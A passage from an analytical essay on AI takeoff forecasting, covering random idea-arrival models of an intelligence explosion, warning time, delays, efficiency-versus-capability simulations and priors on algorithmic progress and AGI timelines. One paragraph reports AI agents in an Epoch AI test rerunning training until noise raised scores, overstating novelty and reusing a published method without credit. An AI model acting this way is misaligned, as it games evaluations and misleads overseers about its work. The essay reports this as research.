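The average total time approaches 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19.0 months. The first nine ideas take 17.3 months on average, which is the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculated. Their figure is therefore a mean, and individual histories can differ greatly from it. The first idea alone takes more than nine months in 14% of histories.

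### How the size of ideas changes the tails

Li and colleagues calculated the exact distribution for four sizes of idea. They adjusted the initial rate of ideas so that the logarithm of capability starts out growing equally fast in every row.

| Size of each idea | Average first wait | Mean time to blow-up (months) | 5–95% range (months) | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 10<sup>−13</sup> |
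| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 4.5 months | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14.0% |
| Tenfold | 14.9 months | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 19.6% |

Both tails widen with larger ideas because luck averages out less over a few ideas than over many. A thousandfold gain takes nearly 700 ideas of 1% each, and most of them would have to arrive early for a blow-up within a year. The same gain takes only three tenfold ideas, and two or three short waits in a row are not unusual. Long delays are also more likely with so few ideas, since the first tenfold idea takes more than three years in 9% of histories. The wait for the first idea accounts for 83% of the variance when each idea is a tenfold gain, compared with less than 1% when each is a 1% gain.

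The mean rises down the table because a large idea speeds up research only once it is complete. With 1% ideas, each gain slightly shortens the wait for the next, and capability rises tenfold in about 9.9 months. With tenfold ideas, research continues at its original pace until the first one arrives, which takes 14.9 months on average.

How much the mean rises also depends on what the forecaster holds fixed, as it does with compensated jumps. Li and colleagues fixed the average growth of the logarithm of capability. If they had fixed the average growth of capability itself, tenfold ideas would have to be much rarer to give the same average. The mean time to blow-up would then be 27.4 months for doublings and 98.6 months for tenfold ideas, and the chance of blow-up within 12 months would fall to 2.1% and 0.3%. Both are still far above the chance with 1% ideas, so large ideas make an early blow-up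 more likely under either convention. However, tenfold ideas make it more likely than doublings do only when the average growth of the logarithm is fixed.

The phrase "a doubling time of 4.5 months" is ambiguous. An initial growth rate of 0.154 a month would give a 4.5-month doubling if it stayed constant, but in the smooth equation growth speeds up, so the first doubling takes 3.94 months. Setting the first doubling itself to 4.5 months moves the smooth blow-up from 16.65 months to 19.0.

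The table assumes that all ideas are the same size, which makes the date as predictable as it can be for a given mean and initial rate of ideas. If sizes vary, the forecaster is unsure of both when ideas will arrive and how much each will speed up the next. Li and colleagues solved one case exactly, in which many ideas are modest and a few are huge. When this case is matched to the doubling row's initial rate of ideas and its mean of 19.0 months, about one idea in 18 speeds up the next more than tenfold. The standard deviation rises from 7.0 to 9.2 months, and the chance of a blow-up within a year from 14% to 24%.

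The same formulas can represent a history more like that of AI so far, in which past records suggest that large improvements supplied roughly an eighth of progress. If tenfold ideas supply 12% of the initial growth in the logarithm of capability and 1% ideas supply the rest, a tenfold idea arrives about once in ten years at the starting pace, close to the record of one Transformer in 11 years. The mean time to blow-up is 17.4 months, only slightly later than with 1% ideas alone, but the standard deviation rises from 0.7 to 2.9 months. The chance of blow-up within a year is roughly 8%, and the tenfold ideas account for nearly all of the forecast's early tail.

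### Whether it happens, and how much warning there is

Randomness doesn't change whether this model blows up. If $r$, the returns to software research, is above 1, then $\varepsilon$ is positive and the waits between ideas shrink by a constant factor on average, so their sum is finite with probability 1, whatever the distribution of idea sizes. If $r$ is exactly 1 the waits stay the same length, and if it is below 1 they get longer, so the sum is infinite in both cases. A run of lucky ideas can't make a process with $r$ below 1 blow up, and only raises the level from which it slows down.

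Relative uncertainty about the time left until blow-up also stays constant as blow-up approaches, because after any number of ideas the remaining time is the same sum of waits with every wait scaled down. For doubling-sized ideas, the remaining time always averages 4.2 times the current expected wait, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is 9.7 to 31.9 months at the start and 2.5 to 8.3 months after five doublings. In both cases the upper end is 3.3 times the lower end.

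If a government needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time, it has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so it would already be too late. These results assume that the forecaster knows $\varepsilon$ and the current rate of ideas. In practice, forecasters would be uncertain about both, and that uncertainty could shrink as ideas arrived.

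Large ideas also leave less warning. Li and colleagues asked how many ideas an observer must see to tell accelerating progress from a steady exponential, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. They made the task easy by assuming that the observer sees the exact arrival time of every idea and knows the initial rate and how much each idea would raise that rate if progress were accelerating.

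| Size of each idea | Ideas needed | Average time to a verdict (months) | Gain in capability by then | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 3.6x | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 17x | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 512x | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 100,000x | 0.3 |

An observer of tenfold ideas needs only five of them to distinguish the process from steady progress, but waiting for those five takes up 99% of the expected time to blow-up. Small ideas give earlier warning because they supply many more data points for the same gain in capability. The evidence from $n$ small ideas grows roughly as $n^3$, since later waits differ more and more from what steady progress would produce. If the observer doesn't know the initial rate, Li and colleagues expect the test to need about 1.6 times as many small ideas, though they haven't proved this.

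Real observers see model releases, not the arrival of ideas. In a note on measuring AI agents' performance, METR (2026) calls acceleration in capabilities a lagging metric because it is visible only after a developer has built the better model. Observers also have to separate the contribution of research done by AI from those of human researchers and training compute. Epoch AI finds that its capabilities index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year at the frontier compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. That looks like one change of slope followed by steady progress, with no sign yet of continuing acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to this feedback loop are also getting harder to measure.

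Figures from inside AI companies could give earlier warning. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports of such indicators. An observer who could track research inputs directly could use more than the arrival times in the test above.

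### The late tail from uncertain returns

Uncertainty about $\varepsilon$ affects the late tail much more than random arrival does. In the smooth equation, the time to blow-up is $1/(\varepsilon g)$, where $g$ is the initial growth rate, so it exceeds $t$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and $1/(gt)$. If the forecaster's distribution for $\varepsilon$ is roughly flat near zero, the probability of this is proportional to $1/t$ when $t$ is long, so doubling $t$ only halves the chance of a longer wait. Li and colleagues proved that this $1/t$ tail also holds when ideas arrive at random. It makes the mean waiting time infinite even if blow-up is certain to happen eventually.

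They illustrated this with one of the published 90% intervals for $r$, from 0.73 to 2.09. A lognormal distribution with that interval gives a 74% chance that $r$ is above 1. When $r$ is above 1, the median time to blow-up is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7.4% chance of more than ten. If the forecaster instead knows that $r$ is 1.386 and leaves only the arrival of ideas to chance, the probability of waiting more than five years is about 0.015% if each idea is a doubling and 4% if each is a tenfold gain. Random waits have an exponential tail, which soon becomes much thinner than $1/t$.

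With the smooth equation and $\beta$ kept at 1.01, the same distribution also gives about a 25% chance of blow-up within 12 months, more than any row of the table by idea size. A forecaster who is this unsure of the returns to research therefore already assigns more probability to an early blow-up than tenfold ideas would produce with known returns.

The estimate of $\varepsilon$ is also fragile because it depends on a $\lambda$ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord describes $\lambda$ as at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If $\lambda$ were 1 and $\beta$ stayed at 1.01, $\varepsilon$ would be −0.01 and there would be no blow-up. If the ratio $r$ stayed at 1.386 instead, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.28 and the smooth blow-up would come after about 23 months. Historical data don't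 show whether to hold $\beta$ or $r$ fixed once AI does the research.

### Delays and limits

In the Good process, every idea improves the research workforce immediately. In practice, developers often have to train a new model first, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If each idea produces a doubling, the average wait for the third idea is already shorter than three months.

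Any fixed delay, however short, removes the blow-up. Li and colleagues showed this with an equation in which the workforce at time $t$ depends on capability at an earlier time:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\big(k\,A(t-D)\big)^{\lambda}$$

During any period of length $D$, the researchers are no better than the AI that existed when the period began, so progress within the period is finite. Only finitely many such periods fit before any given date, so capability at that date is finite too. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain roughly half a year later.

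The delay also matters for finite gains. With the same parameters as before and a three-month delay, solving this equation numerically gives a thousandfold gain at about 33 months, compared with 15.5 months without the delay. A forecaster who uses the Good process to predict dates within a few years should therefore treat deployment time as a main parameter.

Ord reaches the same conclusion in a different way. He models self-improvement as a series of cycles, each lasting one "generation time". A blow-up requires infinitely many cycles in a finite period, so generation times must shrink towards zero, and quickly. If the $n$-th cycle takes $1/n$ years, the total time is infinite and there is no blow-up, but if each cycle takes half as long as the last, the total is finite. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects any explosive period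 to end when developers can't shorten the cycle further.

Some ideas avoid part of the delay, because developers can improve a finished model or the tools around it without training a new one. Li and colleagues warn that their result doesn't cover a system that also has instantaneous feedback. That feedback might restore the blow-up, or its easy gains might run out.

The rate of ideas in the model also doesn't depend on compute or data. If experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data reviewed by Chan and colleagues suggest that software progress alone can't produce an explosion. Researchers don't yet know whether experiments have to grow that much. If the rate of ideas levels off for this or any other reason, the waits between ideas stop shrinking and blow-up becomes impossible.

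A company could also spend part of its artificial workforce on something other than capabilities, such as safety research. Diverting a constant half of it would delay the smooth blow-up from 16.65 to about 44 months but not prevent it. To reduce the explosion to ordinary exponential growth, the diverted share would have to rise with capability, reaching 47% when capability had grown tenfold and 85% when it had grown a thousandfold. Even then, human oversight of AI wouldn't necessarily keep up. In one example from Li and colleagues, almost the whole workforce ends up on oversight, but oversight still falls further and further behind capability because ideas for improving it become harder to find too quickly.

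### What counts as an idea

The whole comparison of tails depends on the size of an idea, which has no direct measure. Li and colleagues treat it as a free parameter. Estimates of past jumps offer a guide, but the size of even a famous discovery such as the Transformer varies with the scale of compute.

The spread in blow-up times depends as much on how one idea is defined as on its size. If each tenfold idea needs three steps in sequence, such as a theory, a small experiment and a version that works at scale, and the steps take equally long on average, the mean time to blow-up stays at 25.2 months. The standard deviation falls from 16.4 months to 9.5, because long and short steps partly cancel. Relative to the mean, tenfold ideas in three steps are about as predictable as single-step doublings. The wide range in the bottom row of the table therefore comes partly from treating a large discovery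 as one sudden event.

The Good process also treats ideas as independent, which is doubtful. The wait for the next idea depends on past ideas only through the current level of capability, and each idea multiplies capability in full. Real discoveries overlap, and in earlier experiments on language models, the combined gain from a set of improvements was much smaller than the product of their separate gains. A breakthrough can also lead to a group of related ideas, which would make discoveries arrive in clusters. This would widen both tails further, since an early breakthrough would bring the related ideas with it, and all of them would be missing if the breakthrough didn't happen.

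### Do more capable systems find large ideas yet?

The central assumption is that greater capability makes ideas arrive more often without making them smaller. Epoch AI tested part of this assumption in October 2026 by asking AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its mistakes. Neither of the two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had seen the paper on this method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

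Neither agent found anything comparable. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its version trained much more slowly. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. Its improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores, and their write-ups overstated how novel the results were.

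Newer models did better but still fell short of the human result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Implementing a known idea was therefore an obstacle too. The Good process leaves this obstacle out because it assumes that every idea takes effect immediately.

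This is one task, with one human method as the standard, and Owen and Bye think that models from a year earlier would have done much worse. AI has already made large discoveries elsewhere. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions, with a smooth external force, can develop a singularity in finite time. Mathematics may be easier because a computer can check a proof, whereas testing a new training method takes many expensive and noisy experiments. Mathematics also shows how hard it is to count ideas. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, in 372 groups of related results, and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error.

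On narrower research tasks, better models already save people time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Optimising a script involves many small gains, and AI has helped most clearly with these so far. If AI speeds up small improvements while large ones keep arriving at a human pace, the small ones will make up a growing share of progress, and the spread of dates will be closer to the top rows of the table than to the bottom.

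## Priors on the pace of efficiency gains in a 2026 takeoff simulation

The Good process, like most takeoff models, describes the level of AI with one number, so enough copies of a weak system can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers this implausible for AI research, since it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead uses separate measures for how many research tasks AI can do and how much it costs to do them. The chance of a self-sustaining acceleration then depends mainly on the cost, so it also depends on how Tadepalli combines four conflicting estimates of how fast that cost is falling.

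### Capability and efficiency

In the model, *capability* ($\alpha$) is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* ($\nu$) is the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. The compute in question runs finished models rather than training new ones. Its quantity stays fixed, as does the number of human researchers. Both margins improve with the level of AI technology, $A$:

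$$1 - \alpha = A^{-\mu}, \qquad \nu = cA^{\eta}$$

$A$ grows with research output through the same kind of equation that defines $r$, with the same exponents $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

Research tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. The parameter $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much it does. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no compute for the tasks it can do, but humans still have to do the rest, which limits research output. Even with unlimited compute, $L$ human researchers can't raise output above $L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$. With Tadepalli's baseline $\sigma$ of 0.61, halving $1-\alpha$, the share of tasks that only humans can do, raises this ceiling about sixfold. If only capability improves, the fixed compute is spread over more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows.

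An explosion therefore requires both the efficiency return, $r_E$, and the capability return, $r_C$, to exceed 1. The smaller of the two determines whether progress eventually speeds up or slows down. The efficiency return is the returns to software research applied to the cost of running AI. It equals the growth rate of efficiency, $g_\nu$, divided by the growth rate of research input, $g_R$, or $\lambda\eta/\beta$ in terms of the model's exponents. The capability return is the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, $g_\alpha$, divided by $(1-\sigma)g_R$. All three growth rates are in natural logarithms per year, so a rate of 0.92 means growth by a factor of $e^{0.92}$, or 2.5, each year.

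Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates $g_\alpha$ from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Judging by how long humans take on 96 of METR's tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. The baseline capability return is 3.45, well above 1, and the baseline efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

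### What the Monte Carlo found

Tadepalli drew six uncertain inputs independently, 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough, and in 7% only efficiency did. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, a result Tadepalli considers more robust than the 49%. The 49% is a share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli explicitly declines to call it the probability of an explosion.

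To find out which input matters most, Tadepalli calculated how much of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome would disappear, on average, if a forecaster learned one input exactly. Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45%, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

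The efficiency return also depends on the growth rate of research input, which is its denominator. Tadepalli puts that rate at 0.86 a year, based on staff numbers at leading AI companies since late 2022, but some of the efficiency estimates cover 2012 to 2023. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would give a return of about 4.4 instead of 1.07. Tadepalli acknowledges the mismatch in periods, but the range for research input growth, 0.64 to 1.15, is still well above the sector-wide rate.

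### Four estimates behind one rate

The simulation requires an estimate of how fast a fixed task gets cheaper to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this. They collected the prices of running AI models on standard benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 and estimated how fast the price of a given score fell. To exclude the effect of falling profit margins, they looked at models with downloadable weights, which any company can host. After they divided out hardware improvements, the remaining reduction on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was 3.2-fold a year.

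Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight and divides the rest equally among three estimates of training efficiency. The first is from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The second is from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. The third is the part of the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that doesn't depend on scale, a factor of 2.6 in 11 years. The standard deviations in the table are derived from the published intervals and apply to the natural logarithm of the rate.

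| Source | Rate a year | Doubling time | Standard deviation of log rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.17 | 7 months | 0.45 | 1/2 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 0.99 | 8.4 months | 0.29 | 1/6 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.92 | 9 months | 0.47 | 1/6 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 0.09 | 7.7 years | 0.29 (borrowed) | 1/6 |

Tadepalli uses the weighted averages of the rates (0.92) and of the standard deviations (0.40) as the median and log standard deviation of a log-normal prior. This gives a median doubling time of about 9 months, with a 95% range of about 4 to 20 months.

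The estimate with half the weight is the least secure. It rests on 35 price observations for one benchmark, and other samples in the same study imply annual changes in efficiency ranging from 0.85-fold, a decline, to 8.2-fold. Using all models on the same benchmark, not only those that were the best value at release, gives a factor of 2.6. That would lower the pooled rate to 0.82 and the efficiency return to 0.95, just below the threshold.

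The 0.09 differs from the others because it excludes the Transformer and the better balance of model size and data, the two largest discoveries in that record, whose benefits grow with scale. It is therefore close to a trend with the breakthroughs removed, whereas the 0.99 includes them. If Tadepalli had used the whole 3,360-fold gain, the source's rate would have been 0.74, the pooled rate would have been about 1.03 and the share of draws with an explosion would have risen from 49% to about 58%. Excluding the two discoveries makes some sense for a model with fixed compute, since developers can't get more out of an old discovery by scaling it up. But it assumes that no similar discovery will happen in future.

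### Averaging and mixing

A forecaster with several conflicting estimates can average them into one distribution or keep a separate distribution for each and mix them. Tadepalli calls the method a linear pool, a name that usually refers to a mixture, but the formula averages:

$$m = \sum_j w_j g_j, \qquad s = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

Here $m$ is the median of the prior and $s$ is its log standard deviation, while $g_j$, $s_j$ and $w_j$ are the rate, log standard deviation and weight of source $j$. Disagreement between the sources doesn't affect the width of the prior. If all four rates had been 0.92, with the same relative uncertainties, the prior would be just as wide.

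The slow estimate therefore only lowers the centre of the distribution, even though Tadepalli gave its source a weight of one in six. A rate of 0.09 is nearly six standard deviations below the median, and the chance of a draw that low is about 3 in a billion, so 200,000 draws would almost certainly not include one.

A true mixture would draw from the slow source's own distribution one time in six. Its log standard deviation would be about 1.0 instead of 0.40, and 84% of its variance would come from disagreement between the sources. With Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged, about 50% of draws would produce an explosion, almost the same as before, but explosions would be practically impossible in the sixth of draws from the slow source and would happen in about 60% of the rest. Learning the rate of efficiency growth would also remove about 53% of the uncertainty instead of 45%, which strengthens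 Tadepalli's case for measuring it better.

Averaging is reasonable when the sources measure the same quantity and differ because of noise. In that case, more sources should narrow the distribution. Mixing is better when they measure different things and the forecaster doesn't know which is relevant. That seems closer to the situation here. But mixing these four estimates as they stand leaves an implausible gap, with only about 1% of the probability between 0.2 and 0.4 a year. A forecaster who takes the slow estimate seriously should probably widen it enough to fill the gap.

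Independent evidence supports taking the slow estimate seriously. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If companies with better algorithms use less data, a statistical model attributes too little of the improvement to data and too much to the passage of time. In experiments with fixed algorithms, errors fall with the amount of data raised to the power of 0.37, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated an exponent of only about 0.04. As a first pass, this suggests that the paper overstates algorithmic progress about ninefold. Dividing 0.99 by nine gives 0.11, close to the slow estimate.

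Whitfill treats this number with caution because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if companies with the most data also have the best algorithms. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% or 16.5%, depending on the direction of that correlation.

### How wide the published intervals are

Tadepalli's 95% range, 0.42 to 2.02 a year, is similar to the intervals in its older sources, but its upper bound is much lower than those of several newer estimates. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 1.27 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61. They measured how much longer the tasks AI can complete become with extra compute when the algorithms stay the same. They used this to infer the growth in effective compute from the observed growth in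 task length, then subtracted the growth in physical compute. Tadepalli uses this estimate for the software share of capability growth but leaves it out of the efficiency prior.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They estimated how much capability rises with training compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, and attributed the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Their central estimate of algorithmic progress was a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

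| Estimate | Rate a year | Interval | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.92 | 0.33–2.08 | 9 (4–25) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, preferred model | 0.99 | 0.58–1.85 | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, ten models pooled | 1.07 | 0.47–5.55 | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 1.27 | 0.67–3.61 | 6.6 (2.3–12.5) |
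| Ho and colleagues | 1.79 | 0–3.91 | 4.6 (2.1 to no doubling) |
| Tadepalli's prior | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 9 (4–20) |

The third row is a real case of mixing. The researchers pooled all the doubling-time estimates from the ten statistical models that best predicted held-out data. The median barely moved, but the fast end of the interval went from a 6-fold gain a year to a 256-fold gain, because the pool included the extremes of each model's range of estimates.

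The fast tails in the other two recent estimates arise largely because both methods divide by the effect of extra compute on capability. If that effect might be small, the implied rate of algorithmic progress might be very high. In the study by Ho and colleagues, the effect was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and this difference moved the estimate from 4-fold to 20-fold a year. They trust the Llama 3.1 figure less, though they found no strong reason to exclude it. Such tails reflect uncertainty about a measurement, so they are a poor guide to the chance of a breakthrough.

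Summaries for policymakers vary as much as the studies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year, from a single 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) puts the contribution of algorithms shared across the industry at only 7.5-fold over its entire study period, while the compute of leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Most of these figures concern training, so they don't directly contradict a prior about the cost of running AI. However, Tadepalli's prior gives only about a 1 in 3,000 chance to a rate above 3.61, the top of the interval from Whitfill and colleagues.

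### What a fatter tail would change

A doubling time under three months requires a gain of more than 16-fold a year, or a continuous growth rate above 2.77. Tadepalli's log-normal prior gives this only a 0.3% chance, even though it has no upper limit, unlike the bounded priors in the Forethought simulation.

The next table lists several alternatives to the prior. The Student t rows use a t distribution with three degrees of freedom for the logarithm of the rate, keeping the median at 0.92. One has the same 95% range as Tadepalli's prior, and the other has the same scale, 0.40, which keeps the middle of the distribution nearly the same. The last row uses a log-normal with the same median but the full spread of the mixture. The last column leaves Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged.

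| Prior on the rate | Doubling time under 3 months | Doubling time over 5 years | Draws with an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's log-normal | 0.3% | 0.0001% | 49% |
| Student t, same 95% range | 1.0% | 0.2% | 51% |
| Student t, same scale | 3.5% | 0.9% | 49% |
| Mixture of the four sources | 1.6% | 15% | 50% |
| Log-normal, spread of the mixture | 14% | 3% | 46% |

The fat tail multiplies the chance of a three-month doubling time by three to twelve, but moves the headline probability of an explosion by at most about two percentage points. An explosion requires only that efficiency grows faster than research input, and that threshold lies near the middle of the prior. Any draw above the threshold counts the same, however high the rate. Forecasters can therefore infer almost nothing about the early tail from the 49% figure. Those interested in dates would need the whole distribution,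 because the rate also affects how soon an explosion comes.

The last two rows have the same spread but very different tails. The mixture is wide mainly because one source reports very slow progress, so most of the mixture's extra probability goes to slow progress. Fitting a symmetric curve to that spread gives a 14% chance of extremely fast progress, although no source reported progress that fast. A forecaster who widens a prior to reflect disagreement can add an unsupported early tail by ignoring the direction of the disagreement.

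### A fast rate and a late breakthrough

Every draw has one constant rate of progress, as in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. A fat tail on that rate therefore represents the possibility that efficiency has been growing very fast all along. It doesn't represent a sudden breakthrough, even if the total gain is the same.

Tadepalli's median rate is about 0.4 OOMs a year, or 2 OOMs in five years. A thousandfold gain (3 OOMs) over the same period could come from a steady rate of 0.6 OOMs a year, or from a rate of 0.4 plus a breakthrough that adds 1 OOM at the end of the fourth year. After two years, efficiency would have grown about 16-fold in the first case and only about 6-fold in the second.

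They also affect the model differently. The faster rate gives an efficiency return of 1.38/0.86, or 1.6, which is well above the threshold. The breakthrough multiplies $c$ in the equation for efficiency by 10 but doesn't change $\eta$, so the return stays at 1.07. An analyst who saw only the five-year total would calculate 1.6 in both cases and wrongly conclude that the breakthrough had raised the returns to research.

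The two claims can also have very different probabilities. A doubling time of three months, sustained for five years, means a millionfold gain. A single year with a 16-fold gain is much less extreme, since a 6.4-fold breakthrough on top of the median trend would be enough. If breakthroughs of at least that size arrived once in 11 years and took effect immediately, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 36%. The 0.3% in Tadepalli's prior applies to the permanent rate and does not limit the chance of one such year.

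The past record is of limited help in telling a constant rate of progress from a changing one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared progress before and after several cut-off years and found a pronounced difference only for 2017, which it didn't present as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. The test had too little data to rule out smaller changes. Ho and colleagues tested their own method on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two to three months, but the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. On real data, it found a near-doubling of the pace in April 2024. Its straight-line fits allow for a change of slope but have no separate term for a jump.

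## Semi-informative priors and insight counts, which forecast by waiting for discoveries

Takeoff simulations like Tadepalli's start from a measured rate of progress. Some older AGI forecasts don't use one. They assume that AGI arrives when researchers make the right discovery, or enough discoveries, and estimate the remaining wait from how long the search has already lasted.

### Counting years without success

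*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) asks what someone could reasonably believe about when AGI would arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person hears how much effort researchers are making and that they haven't built AGI, but nothing else about what AI can do. In the simplest version, every calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

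Laplace's *rule of succession* is a standard formula for this situation. It starts by treating every chance of success per trial, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, so after $n$ failures the next trial has a $1/(n + 2)$ chance of success. With 64 failed years by 2020, this gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it would also have given a 50% chance of success in the field's first year and 91% within its first ten.

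Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower *first-trial probability*, $f$. He also added a number of *virtual successes*, $v$, which controls how much each failure counts:

$$P(\text{next trial succeeds}) = \frac{1}{1/f + n/v}$$

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the probability falls to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten. More virtual successes represent greater initial confidence about the difficulty.

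Davidson preferred a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success. After $n$ failures, the chance of success within the next $m$ trials is then $m/(299 + n + m)$. With 64 failures and 16 more trials by 2036, that is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Without the 64 failures it would be 5.1%, so decades of failure only slightly lower the forecast of someone who expected AGI to be hard. Davidson concluded that a forecast well below 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

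The first-trial probability therefore matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had developed, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowered the implied chance of AGI within a century to 25%, or about 1/300 a year. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, but he doubted that they resemble AGI. His preferred range for the first-trial probability, 1/1000 to 1/100, gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

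### What counts as a trial

A calendar year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done. He assumed this total grows 4.3% a year in an ordinary field and 11% a year in AI. One year of AI research is then worth about 2.5 ordinary years, which makes 159 failed trials by 2020 and 40 more trials by 2036. The resulting chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

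Another version counts each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run, and its central estimate is 15%. Davidson gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI so far. The overall result was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

### Why an unknown rate gives a fat late tail

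These forecasts leave a lot of probability on very long waits because the rate of success is unknown. The mathematics is simplest if discoveries arrive as a Poisson process. Suppose the forecaster describes the unknown rate $\lambda$ with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, with shape $a$ and mean $a/b$. For any particular rate, the chance of no discovery by time $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Averaging this over all possible rates gives

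$$P(\text{none by } T) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda T}\, \frac{b^a \lambda^{a-1} e^{-b\lambda}}{\Gamma(a)}\, d\lambda = \left(\frac{b}{b+T}\right)^a$$

Here the chance of a wait longer than $T$ falls only as a power of $T$, rather than exponentially as it would with a known rate. If $a$ is 1, doubling a long wait only halves the chance. Uncertain returns to research produce the same slow decline in the Good process. A fast rate would almost certainly have produced a discovery early, so the longest waits come from the slowest rates.

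Davidson's rule is the same formula in yearly steps, with $a = v$ and $b = v/f$. His preferred values give a 50% chance that AGI takes more than 300 years of effort and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. With half a virtual success, which he also found plausible, the chance that it takes more than 10,000 years rises to 12%.

Suppose discoveries arrive once every 20 years on average. The table compares a forecaster who knows this rate with one whose uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution with $a = 1$ and $b = 20$, which has the same mean. The last column uses a lower known rate that gives the same median wait as the uncertain rate.

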